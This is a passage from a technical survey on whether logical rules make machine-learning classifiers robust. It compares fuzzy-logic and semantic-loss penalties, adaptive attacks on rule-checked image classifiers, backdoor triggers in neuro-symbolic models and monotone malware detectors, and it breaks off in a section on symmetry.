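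The product t-norm is one way to translate "if A, then B" into a formula. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives many others. The table applies five of them to a cat score of 0.9 and an animal score of 0.2. The penalty is 1 minus the rule's degree of truth, and the last two columns show how strongly gradient descent changes each score.

| Translation | Degree of truth when $a > c$ | Penalty | Raises "animal" | Lowers "cat" |
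|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach (product) | $1 - a + ac$ | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | $1 - a + c$ | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Kleene-Dienes | $\max(1-a,\, c)$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel | $c$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | $c/a$ | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.25 |

The translations give similar penalties but different gradients. The Łukasiewicz translation changes both scores by the same amount, whereas the Gödel translation only ever raises the animal score. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a car a cat score of 0.1 and an animal score of 0. The product translation mostly lowers the cat score, which is correct. The Gödel translation instead raises the animal score with a gradient of magnitude 1, and the Goguen translation raises it with a gradient of magnitude 10.

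All five translations agree when the scores are exactly 0 or 1, but for scores in between they differ even on when the rule holds. The Łukasiewicz, Gödel and Goguen penalties are zero whenever the animal score is at least as high as the cat score, so two scores of 0.5 incur no penalty. The product penalty for the same scores is 0.25. The choice of translation therefore affects both which models count as obeying the rule and which of those models training finds.

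van Krieken and colleagues explain why lowering the first score is so often the right repair. For the rule "all ravens are black", most objects are neither ravens nor black. When a model reports a raven that is not black, it has therefore more likely mistaken another object for a raven than misjudged a raven's colour. In experiments on handwritten digits, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) reports that the Gödel and Goguen translations did worse than training without any rules, while a modified product translation did best. A true rule can therefore make a model worse if the translation pushes it towards the wrong repair.

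### Semantic loss

The wording of a rule can also change a fuzzy penalty. Suppose the rule is "exactly one of A and B is true", with scores of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. Under the product t-norm and its matching "or", $a + b - ab$, the wording "A or B, and not both" has a degree of truth of 0.86 × 0.76 = 0.65. The equivalent wording "A and not B, or B and not A" has a degree of truth of 0.56 + 0.06 − 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.59.

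Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid this problem by treating the scores as independent probabilities. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. For this rule, there are two ways for it to hold:

- A is true and B is false, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
- B is true and A is false, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

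The rule therefore holds with probability 0.62, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.48. Equivalent wordings of the rule have the same loss because they are true in the same cases. The derivative of the loss is −0.65 with respect to A's probability and 0.97 with respect to B's, so gradient descent raises A's probability and lowers B's, moving the model towards "A and not B".

If both probabilities were 0.5, the rule would hold with probability 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69, but the gradient would be zero. The rule favours neither answer, so the loss would not move the model towards either one. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that semantic loss reduces the probability of invalid outputs but does not otherwise restrict the model's choice among valid ones. They add a second term that rewards confidence in one valid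 output.

The loss can be slow to compute, because a complex rule may hold in an enormous number of cases. Ahmed and colleagues convert the rule into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that reuses the results of repeated calculations. Computing time is proportional to the size of the circuit, but in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the rule.

Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on MNIST, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. With only 100 labelled images, it raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With all the labels, it raised accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.4%. We would expect this pattern if the rule helped settle questions that the labels left open. However, a simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3% with 100 labels, so most of the gain did not require the logical rule. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary images, not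 sensitivity to small input changes.

### Quantitative linear logic

Developers who want to use many different rules need a consistent way to translate every logical connective. A differentiable logic provides one, turning any formula into a function that gradient descent can use. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compare several in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. Fuzzy logics use values from 0 to 1. The original form of DL2 uses penalties from 0 upwards, adding them for "and" and multiplying them for "or". STL, named after a logic for signals that change over time, uses all real numbers. Affeldt and colleagues consider it unclear which logic is best for training.

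Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Ideally, a translation of "and" would have three properties:

- **Idempotence:** stating a requirement twice has the same effect as stating it once.
- **Associativity:** the grouping of requirements makes no difference.
- **Shadow-lifting:** improving any one part improves the whole.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no translation can have all three properties: idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting. Taking the minimum of two degrees of truth does not have shadow-lifting, because raising the larger value has no effect. Multiplication is not idempotent, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Averaging is idempotent and has shadow-lifting, but it is not associative.

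Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues give up exact idempotence in their 2026 proposal, quantitative linear logic (QLL). Lower values in QLL mean "more true", and a statement counts as true if its value is at most zero. The value of "A and B" is

$$\frac{1}{p}\ln\!\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values of A and B, and $p$ controls how closely the result follows the larger, less true value. Suppose A has a value of 1, so it is violated, and B has a value of −1, so it holds. With $p = 1$, A receives 88% of the gradient and B the other 12%. Taking the larger value would give A all of it. Training on QLL therefore concentrates on the worst violation without ignoring the other requirements. The price is that repeating a requirement adds $(\ln 2)/p$ to its value, which becomes negligible as $p$ grows.

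Their training method also penalizes rule violations near the training points, which penalties applied only at those points miss. For each training example, PGD searches within the perturbation budget for the input that most violates the rule, and training reduces the penalty at that input. This is adversarial training with a logical rule as the target.

Flinkow and colleagues then tested the rules by using a PGD attack to search for violations near each test image and a verification program, limited to 30 seconds per image, to try to prove that there were none. One rule, for small pictures of clothes, divided the classes into clothing and footwear and required the correct class to score higher than every class in the other group. Another required the correct digit to keep the highest score. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets for the proofs.

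| Rule | Logic | Accuracy | Attack found no violation | Proved to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% (19.0) |
| Clothing and footwear | STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 25.8% (11.9) |
| Clothing and footwear | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% (12.3) |
| Correct digit | Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% (0.0) |
| Correct digit | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% (21.6) |
| Correct digit | STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% (0.0) |
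| Correct digit | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% (23.2) |

The Gödel result shows that an attack can greatly understate how often a model breaks a rule. The attack found no violation near 94.7% of the digits, yet the program could not prove the rule for any of the digits it checked. It ran out of time on only 0.4% of them, so nearly all of them had a violation nearby. The attack probably missed these violations because it follows the gradient of the logic's own penalty, and the Gödel penalty is flat wherever the rule holds.

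QLL has the highest proof rate for both rules, with accuracy one or two points lower, but the connectives may not be the main reason. A simpler rule, with no "and" or "or", required the correct digit's score to stay above a fixed threshold. STL and QLL both reached a proof rate of 93.4% on this rule, while DL2 reached 24.2%. All three translate the comparison the same way, except that the DL2 penalty stops changing once the rule holds. On a rule about which faces of a die can be visible together, QLL reached only 14.7%, compared with 6.2% for ordinary training, and both figures varied widely between seeds. Flinkow and colleagues describe these experiments, which used small networks and simple images, as purely demonstrative.

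The two rules in the table also protect against different things. The digit rule limits sensitivity directly, so its proof rate measures certified robustness. The clothing rule is closer to ordinary domain knowledge and restricts the attacker less. Even if this rule holds for every change within the budget, an attacker may still be able to make the network mistake a shirt for a coat.

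## Do rules about which labels go together make a classifier harder to fool?

Rules about which labels go together can make a classifier harder to fool, but most of the benefit depends on attackers not knowing the rules. The most detailed evidence comes from classifiers that give each image several labels, because those labels may contradict each other when the classifier is fooled. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) reports the same scores for ordinary images as its 2020 preprint and adds tests with stronger attacks.

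They used three image collections, each with its own kind of rule:

- ANIMALS has photographs of seven animals, with 26 further labels such as "bird" and "long neck". A typical rule is that a bird that is a good flier is an albatross.
- CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 broader classes. The rules connect each class to its group, so that a lobster must be an invertebrate and a shark must be a fish.
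- PASCAL-Part has 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part. One rule is that a motorbike must show a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle.

Only 30% of the training images had labels, and in ANIMALS and PASCAL-Part most of the labels on those images were also missing. The rules could therefore supply information that the labels did not. Melacci and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, gave it a new output layer and fine-tuned its last convolutional layer. They used the product t-norm to turn the rules into a training penalty.

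The penalty improved the F1 score on ordinary images. This score is high only if most of the labels a network assigns are correct and it misses few that apply. F1 rose from 59.3% to 64.0% on CIFAR-100, from 69.1% to 71.0% on PASCAL-Part, and from 98.6% to 99.2% on ANIMALS. Accuracy in choosing among the 100 specific classes of CIFAR-100 rose by only about one point, so the network became more consistent in its labels without becoming much better at recognising objects.

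### Attacks with and without knowledge of the rules

Melacci and colleagues compared four versions of each network: without rules, with rules as a training penalty, with rules as a run-time check, and with both. In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute network with the same architecture on different data, altered images to fool the substitute, and used those images against the real network.

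In the white-box tests, one of the five attacks was adaptive. It searched for a change $\delta$ within the budget that minimises

$$z_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{wrong}}(x+\delta) + \alpha\,\varphi(x+\delta),$$

where $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ are the network's raw scores for the correct class and a wrong one, $\varphi$ is the total rule violation and $\alpha$ sets its importance. The first two terms make the network give the wrong answer, and the third makes the other labels agree with it. In one example from the preprint by Melacci and colleagues, the attack first turned an albatross into an ostrich, which pushed the violation above the rejection threshold. It then reduced the violation until the image passed the check, and the final change was still almost invisible.

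The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. The $\ell_2$ perturbation budgets were 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. The last row shows a defence that uses no domain rules and rejects images whose internal representations are far from those of the training images.

| Defence | ANIMALS, no attack | ANIMALS, black-box | ANIMALS, white-box | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, black-box | CIFAR-100, white-box |
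|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% | 12.9% | 59.4% | 48.4% | 26.0% |
| Rules in training | 99.1% | 57.5% | 18.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 28.3% |
| Rules as a check | 92.7% | 66.9% | 36.8% | 57.4% | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| Rules in both | 93.2% | 82.2% | 60.7% | 56.7% | 59.5% | 37.6% |
| Neural rejection | 98.6% | 79.2% | 37.3% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 30.4% |

With rules in both places, the ANIMALS network scored 82.2% under the strongest black-box attack and 60.7% under the strongest white-box attack, which was adaptive and took the rules into account. A standard targeted attack that had full access to the network but ignored the rules left the score at 97.3%, because the check caught almost everything the attack produced.

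Melacci and colleagues say that an adaptive attack always evades the check if it is allowed to change the input enough. On ANIMALS, attackers needed larger changes to do the same damage to a network trained with rules. On CIFAR-100, training with rules gave a similar advantage only when the allowed changes were small.

Even the 60.7% is an upper limit, because the adaptive attack used a simpler search method than the standard attacks, which restart several times and adjust their step size. When the ANIMALS network had only the check, a standard attack that ignored the rules did slightly more damage than the adaptive one, leaving 36.8% compared with 39.3%. Its errors were so confident that many happened to be consistent with the rules. An attack that used both the better search and the rules might do more damage than either, but Melacci and colleagues did not try one.

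The budgets were also small. For images of CIFAR-100's size, the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a total change more than 50 times as large as the 0.03 used here. The study shows that rules make some tiny changes less effective, but it doesn't show that the rules protect a network at the budgets common in robustness research.

### Better boundaries or better detection?

The training penalty may move the network's decision boundaries away from real images, which would make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input. The run-time check only rejects some of the inputs that cross those boundaries, without changing the network.

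Most of the measured gain appears only when the check is used. On ANIMALS, the penalty alone raised the lowest white-box score by 5 points, the check alone by 24, and the two together by 48. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gains were 2, 5 and 12 points. The penalty therefore helps mainly by improving the check. One likely reason is that it makes the network's predictions for ordinary images follow the rules more closely. On ANIMALS, it cut the average violation on test images from 0.375 to 0.090. Melacci and colleagues set the rejection threshold by how many ordinary images it would reject, so a network that violates the rules less on ordinary images can have a stricter threshold without rejecting more of them.

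Testing with only one attack can make the penalty seem to change the classifier's decision boundaries much more than it does. Against one standard attack on ANIMALS, the penalty raised accuracy from 21.9% to 51.1%. Against a targeted version of the same attack, it raised accuracy only from 12.9% to 18.0%. The penalty had apparently made errors harder for the first attack to find without removing many of them. In networks where Melacci and colleagues retrained only the output layer, the penalty raised the lowest white-box score on ANIMALS by less than one point.

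Even the small gain from the penalty may not come from the content of the rules. The penalty also applied to unlabelled images, which the networks trained without rules did not use. A simpler penalty that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images might have had a similar effect, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiments with semantic loss. Melacci and colleagues did not test such a penalty.

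The scoring favours the check. A rejected image counts as correct if it was attacked and as wrong if it wasn't. The two rows that include the check therefore lose up to 6 points on unattacked images, but a classifier that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. The CIFAR-100 network with both defences scored 67.0% against one weak black-box method, which gradually adjusts an image by submitting it repeatedly. This was ten points above its score on unattacked images, because the attack turned some ordinary mistakes into rejections, which count as correct.

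Neural rejection had almost the same lowest white-box scores as the rule check alone, and it did not lose accuracy on unattacked images. Rules gave clearly better results only when the network had also trained on them. Melacci and colleagues did not test neural rejection on a network trained with the rules, so it is unclear whether the better results require the rule check.

### Why CIFAR-100's hierarchy helped less

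A check can detect an attack only if the attack changes one label and leaves a related label unchanged. Suppose an attacker turns an albatross into an ostrich by lowering the albatross score to 0.05, but the network still gives "bird" a score of 0.95 and "good flier" a score of 0.9. The rule "a bird that is a good flier is an albatross" then gives a penalty of 0.95 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.81, which is easy to detect. To avoid this penalty, the attacker must also lower the "good flier" score.

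In CIFAR-100, the scores for a class and its group tend to rise and fall together. When Melacci and colleagues inspected images that had fooled the network, they often found a high score for a wrong class and an equally high score for the matching group. If an image of a cloud scores 0.9 for both "lobster" and "invertebrate", the penalty for the rule "every lobster is an invertebrate" is only 0.09. Every lobster in the training data is an invertebrate, so whatever raises the lobster score also raises the invertebrate score. The labels in ANIMALS overlap more. Both giraffes and ostriches have long necks, for example, so the network cannot derive "long neck" from the score for one animal.

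Some errors in CIFAR-100 don't break the hierarchy. Beavers and otters are both aquatic mammals, so an attacker can swap one label for the other without changing the group. The network's predictions also broke the rules more often on ordinary images, so Melacci and colleagues had to use a more lenient threshold.

The two collections differ in many other ways, including the size of the images and the accuracy of the networks, so this comparison can't show that the rules caused the difference. An experiment on ANIMALS alone is better evidence. Melacci and colleagues removed the rules that mention mammals, birds or both, and retrained the network each time. The check worked better against black-box attacks when there were more rules, but there was no clear trend against the adaptive attack, as expected if the attacker can satisfy whichever rules the developer has chosen.

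Adding four false rules or altering four true ones reduced the benefit of the check but did not remove it, since the remaining rules still caught many attacks. The most harmful change was to make four conclusions less specific, so that a rule that had identified a zebra would accept "zebra or tiger". The altered rule was still true of every zebra, but it no longer caught a zebra mislabelled as a tiger. PASCAL-Part's rules are loose in the same way, since any one of four parts is enough for a motorbike.

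### When a rule spreads an error

Melacci and colleagues' check rejects an inconsistent output. A hard constraint instead forces the model to give a consistent output, which may be worse than the original error. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) shows this with two images of handwritten digits. Each digit is between 1 and 4, and the constraint requires them to add up to 5, so the only valid readings are (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1).

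Suppose the images show a 1 and a 4. For the first image, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 2. The second image is almost unreadable, so the network assigns each digit a probability of about 0.25, with 4 slightly ahead. The model multiplies the probabilities for each valid pair and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The correct pair, (1, 4), gets a probability of about 0.9. Without the rule, it would get 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, so the rule increases the model's confidence in the right answer.

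An attacker now alters the first image so that the network gives 1 a probability of 0.1 and 2 a probability of 0.9. Without the rule, the model would output (2, 4), which has one error. With the rule, (2, 4) is impossible because it adds up to 6, so the model outputs (2, 3) with a probability of about 0.9 and gets both digits wrong, even though the attacker changed only the first image.

The same rule can repair the error if the second image is clear. Suppose the network gives 4 a probability of 0.97 and each other digit 0.01. The correct pair has a weight of 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, and the wrong pair (2, 3) has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The model therefore reads (1, 4) with a probability of about 0.91, and the attack fails. In general, the wrong pair beats the correct one when

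$$\frac{p_1(2)}{p_1(1)} > \frac{p_2(4)}{p_2(3)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's probabilities for the first and second digit. In the first case, the attack produces a ratio of 9 on the left against about 1 on the right. In the second case, it is 9 against 97.

The rule favours whichever image the network classifies more confidently, whether or not that classification is correct. An attacker can overcome the clear second image by making the network assign a 99% probability to the first digit being a 2, since 0.99/0.01 is 99. Neural networks often classify adversarial examples with very high confidence, so this may not be much harder than the original attack. Teso also suggests that knowing the rule could help an attacker find the smallest change that corrupts a chosen output. He shows through a worked example that rules can spread errors, but he does not measure how often they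 do.

### Outvoting a wrong attribute

The model can't reliably repair Teso's example because the rule is too weak to show which digit is wrong. Any two valid pairs differ in both digits, so if one digit changes, the model can tell that the pair is invalid. But the invalid pair (2, 4) is equally close to the valid pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3). When a rule ties more digits or labels together, the correct ones can be enough to identify the wrong one. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to recover a message when some symbols arrive wrong.

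Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, apply this idea to image classifiers. A neural probabilistic circuit first uses a neural network to estimate attributes of the image, such as a road sign's colour, shape and symbol. A second component, the probabilistic circuit, has learned which attributes go with which class. The system combines them as

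$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid a),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ a class and $a$ a combination of attributes. The first factor comes from the neural network and the second from the circuit.

Chen and Zhao prove that an attack cannot change the class probabilities by more than it changes the probabilities of the attribute combinations. They conclude that the circuit adds no vulnerability. But the theorem doesn't guarantee any protection, because it doesn't limit how far an attack can change the attributes. It also doesn't apply to Teso's model, which discards invalid combinations and rescales the rest.

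Their robust version changes the way the two components combine. Let $d$ be the smallest number of attributes that differ between typical combinations of two different classes. The system counts a combination towards a class if it differs from one of that class's typical combinations in at most

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. If $d$ is 3, then $r$ is 1, so the system tolerates one wrong attribute. For Teso's pairs, $d$ is 2 and $r$ is 0.

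Suppose a no-entry sign is red, round and has a slash, and an attack makes the network give "blue" a probability of 98% while "round" and "slash" stay at 99% each. The combination "red, round, slash" then has a probability of only about 2%, and "blue, round, slash" has 96%. The original circuit may never have been trained on a blue no-entry sign and could assign it to any class. The blue combination differs from the correct one by only one attribute, so the robust version counts both towards "no entry", and the class keeps about 98% of the weight.

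Chen and Zhao tested this with PGD attacks under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with budgets of up to 0.11, or about 28/255. The task was to add five handwritten digits shown in images. When an attack at the largest budget targeted one digit, the original circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust version's stayed above 80%. When the attack targeted two digits, the robust version was 37 percentage points ahead of the best alternative. Its advantage shrank when the attack targeted more digits than the two it could tolerate ($r$ = 2). Without an attack, both versions were more than 99% accurate.

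These results depend on an artificial rule. Chen and Zhao allowed only certain combinations of digits, chosen so that any two with different sums differ in all five places. With ordinary digits, changing a single digit changes the sum and gives another valid combination. In that case, $d$ is 1 and $r$ is 0, and the robust version cannot correct any errors. They also restricted the combinations in their other datasets to keep the classes far apart.

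In the subset of real road signs that Chen and Zhao used, diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network may learn to judge colour partly by shape. An attack on one attribute then damages several, and the robust version did about as well as the original. Both were more accurate than other attribute-based models at small attack budgets, but this advantage faded as the budget grew. When Chen and Zhao adversarially trained the attribute network, attacks spread less between attributes and both versions became more robust. In the digit images, by contrast, each digit has its own part of the picture, which probably makes it easier to damage one without affecting the others.

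None of these attacks was adaptive. They had full access to the attribute network, but were designed to make attributes wrong rather than to produce a particular wrong class. An attacker who knew the typical combinations could aim for the nearest one from another class and change only the attributes that differ. If $d$ is 3, changing two attributes to match would bring the image within one attribute of the new class. The attributes all come from one image, so a single change to the image can affect several at once.

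The distance between classes could also support a guarantee. Suppose a system reports the class of the nearest typical combination, and a verification program proves that no change within the budget can make more than $r$ attributes wrong. Then the reported class can't change, even if the attacker knows the whole system. The program would still have to prove this about the neural network, since the rule only tolerates up to $r$ wrong attributes. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* that Manginas and colleagues have developed a formal method for verifying systems that combine neural networks with probabilistic logic.

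### Triggers planted during training

Corallo and colleagues studied backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and gives them false labels. The trained model behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger. Unlike adversarial examples, backdoor attacks interfere with training, but they are still a useful test of what rules can block.

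One study compared DeepProbLog, a system in which a neural network recognises concepts in an image and a fixed logic program derives the answer from them, with an ordinary network that had the same image-processing layers but a learned output layer in place of the program. The attacker altered 10% of the training examples but couldn't change the program. In the arithmetic tasks, the model saw one handwritten digit and received a second number directly, which the attacker couldn't change either. In a clothing task, it had to name an item compatible with a second, known item. In a driving task, it had to choose a car's actions from a picture of the road.

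The rules limit what a trigger can achieve. If the attacker wants every sum to be 13, the trigger can make the network classify one number as a 6, but the answer is 13 only when the other number is 7. Corallo and colleagues define a target's reachability as the largest share of inputs that a single false concept can send to that target. For a sum of 13, it is about 10%. For a product of 13, it is zero, because 13 is prime and both numbers are below 10. For a product of 0, it is 100%, because zero times anything is zero.

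The table shows how often each attack produced its target output. The ranges cover three kinds of trigger: a patch, a slight warping of the image and a fake reflection. A fourth kind failed on the arithmetic tasks even without rules.

| Task and target | Reachability | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 13 | 10% | 84–99.9% | 8–10% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 60–89% | 0% |
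| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 93–99.9% | 91–99.9% |
| Clothing, "bag" | 81% | 99–99.9% | 80–82% |
| Driving, "forward" | 100% | 51–98% | 59–97% |
| Driving, "forward" and "stop" together | 0% | 42–99.7% | 0% |

The rules blocked the attack completely when the target contradicted them, and made almost no difference when every input could reach the target. In the driving task, the program prevents the car from choosing to move and stop at once. But an attacker would rather make the car drive forward when it should stop, and the rules allow that.

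Untargeted attacks, which aim only for a wrong answer, usually succeeded. The false label was the next one in the list, so a sum of 12 became 13. On addition, the patch worked on 98.4% of inputs without rules and 92.6% with them. The warping trigger worked on 55.6% without rules and 86.4% with them, although its success without rules varied widely between seeds. The model could produce these errors without breaking the rules of arithmetic by classifying each digit as one higher. On driving, rules changed the success rate by less than two percentage points for any trigger. They helped somewhat more on clothing, where the patch's success fell from 99.7% to 78.3%.

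Multiplication was the exception, with rules reducing the warping trigger's success from 83.3% to 0.6% and the reflection's from 91.2% to 12.7%. The attacker's false labels added one to the product, which often gives a number that the model cannot reach by misreading the digit. For example, 3 × 4 is 12, but no digit multiplied by 4 gives 13. The protection therefore depends on which false labels the attacker chooses. If the attacker instead used the product for the next digit up, such as 16 rather than 12, the model could learn the error without breaking the rules. Corallo and colleagues didn't test this attack.

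Even with rules, and with only 1% of the training examples altered, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster in the networks' internal representations. The networks had learned to recognise the trigger, and the rules only restricted which wrong answers it could cause.

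## Do rules about how the output may respond to the input reduce sensitivity?

Rules about how the output may respond to the input do reduce sensitivity, and some hold even against an attacker who knows them. One such rule is that adding content to a file must never make a classifier rate it as safer. These rules can block an attack more directly than rules about labels, which allow any response to the input that ends in a consistent answer. But each response rule covers only certain changes, and most lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

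### Monotone malware detectors

Antivirus software often classifies a program by a list of features, such as the functions it imports and the files it opens. Suppose a linear detector adds 3 points for a function that encrypts files, subtracts 1 point for each of several functions common in games, and flags any program that scores above zero. Ransomware with the encryption function scores 3. If its author adds four game functions without using them, the score falls to −1 and the program passes, although it does the same damage.

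A detector is monotone if raising a feature can never lower its score. In a linear detector, this means no weight is negative. The game functions then can't offset the encryption function, so the ransomware's score stays at 3 or more. If attackers can only add features, they cannot hide a program that a monotone detector already flags, even if they know every weight.

The protection depends on finding features that attackers cannot lower. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, examined 13 feature categories from an earlier detector and kept 8. They dropped network addresses, for example, because attackers can easily switch to new ones. They also redefined some features. An attacker can easily remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't easily obtain one, so they set the new feature to 1 when the signature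 is missing.

On programs that appeared after training, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector. Both wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless programs. The ordinary detector also had access to features dropped from the monotone one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of monotonicity.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. One such combination caught 73% of malware, again with about 1% false alarms. The monotone detector alone caught 56%. Attackers could not hide those programs by adding features, but they could still hide the 17% that only the other detector caught.

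Microsoft began using monotone models in its antivirus service in late 2018. They catch less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. By Microsoft's count, one monotone model protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models miss. Microsoft's models ignore signatures because some attackers have obtained trusted certificates by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues' shorter list of well-known signers offers some protection against this, but not if an attacker steals a listed company's signing key.

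### Where monotonicity can fail

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove that a detector is safe if no change the attacker can make lowers a feature's value and no increase in a feature's value lowers the detector's score. The guarantee requires both conditions.

EMBER, a widely used feature set for Windows programs, does not meet the condition on features because some of its features are proportions. If 30 of a file's 100 characters are of one kind, adding 100 characters of other kinds lowers the proportion from 30% to 15%. An attacker can therefore lower a feature just by adding content, and a monotone detector may then lower its score.

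Gimenez and colleagues ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. With EMBER features, an ordinary neural network still detected 82.0% of the samples after the attacks, and a monotone one detected 71.5%. For a method based on decision trees, the ordinary version detected 75.0% and the monotone version 73.5%. Monotonicity did not help when attackers could lower the features, and it may have made the neural network easier to fool.

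With 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to lower, no attack fooled either the monotone network or the ordinary one. The ordinary network was also much better at separating malware from harmless programs, with an AUC of 89.9% against 69.0%. Choosing better features was enough to stop the attacks in these tests, but monotonicity adds a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried, provided that attackers cannot lower the features.

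Combining fragile features can sometimes make them safe. If an attacker replaces one file-opening function with an equivalent one, the count for the original function falls but the total for both stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues trained a layer to find such combinations from examples of attacks and placed a monotone network on top. The combined model resisted 96.0% of attacks and had an AUC of 93.0%, slightly better than the ordinary network's 91.6%. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of change in those examples.

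Adding harmless features can lower a neural network's score even if the inputs and weights of its final layer are non-negative. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this constraint prevents the problem, but earlier layers can still subtract harmless features from malicious ones. Suppose a hidden neuron computes max(0, *m* − *b*), where *m* counts malicious features and *b* counts harmless ones. Its output is never negative, so the constraint allows the final layer to give it a positive weight, and adding harmless features can then lower the score.

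Fleshman and colleagues reported that non-negative weights reduced successful attacks to almost zero on MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), later studies fooled the restricted network by appending bytes. This may be because MalConv fills the unused space after a file with a special padding value. Appended bytes overwrite this padding, so the attack replaces part of the network's input instead of only adding to it.

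### The cost of ignoring harmless features

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested monotone detectors on 224,965 Android apps, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. They also tested five attacks, each adding at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malware app. The strongest was a white-box attack that repeatedly added whichever piece lowered the detector's score most.

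Their own detector, MalSets, converts each feature into 200 numbers and keeps the highest value in each of the 200 positions across all the features. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them. A final layer with non-negative weights then turns them into a score. The earlier layers need no restriction.

The table compares the detectors' F1 scores. The last column gives the share of detected malware that the white-box attack managed to hide.

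| Detector | F1 without an attack | Malware hidden by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5% | 100% |
| Same network, non-negative final layer | 17.5% | 100% |
| Same network, all weights non-negative | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets design, unrestricted final layer | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

The second row confirms that restricting only the final layer of an ordinary network gives no protection. MalSets is fully protected against additions and slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, but part of its accuracy comes from using every feature, while the ordinary network uses only 10,000 selected ones. It is fairer to compare MalSets with the same design without the restriction, which scores almost 10 points higher when there is no attack.

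This drawback is hard to avoid. If a harmless app has all the features of a malware app and some others, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses the 10,000 selected features, but only 3% when it uses every feature.

Frequent retraining offers some protection without monotonicity. When the white-box attack altered every malware app and the detectors were retrained monthly on newly labelled examples, the unrestricted design reached an F1 of 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. When attackers also avoided the apps that analysts would choose to label, the unrestricted design's score fell to 30.3%, while MalSets' score stayed the same. However, MalSets' guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious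 features.

Harmless features carry real information about whether a program is malware, but attackers can easily fake them. Monotonicity is therefore more than a way of choosing among equally accurate detectors.

The approach also depends on attackers wanting to move the score in only one direction. In photographs, they can make pixels lighter or darker, and neither change is always safe. Fleshman and colleagues found only limited benefits for images. With softmax, the usual output function for several classes, requiring non-negative weights in the final layer does not restrict the predictions a model can make. Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so adding the same large number to every weight makes all the weights positive without changing any prediction.

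### Symmetry

Symmetry rules suit images better, because many transformations leave an image's correct label unchanged. A classifier is invariant to a transformation if applying it to the input doesn't change the output. Designers often achieve this with equivariant layers, whose outputs shift or rotate along with the image.

An invariant classifier is completely safe against the transformation itself, but the rule does not limit its response to other changes. Suppose a classifier $f$ is invariant to a rotation $T$, so that $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every image $x$. Then, for any small change $\delta$,

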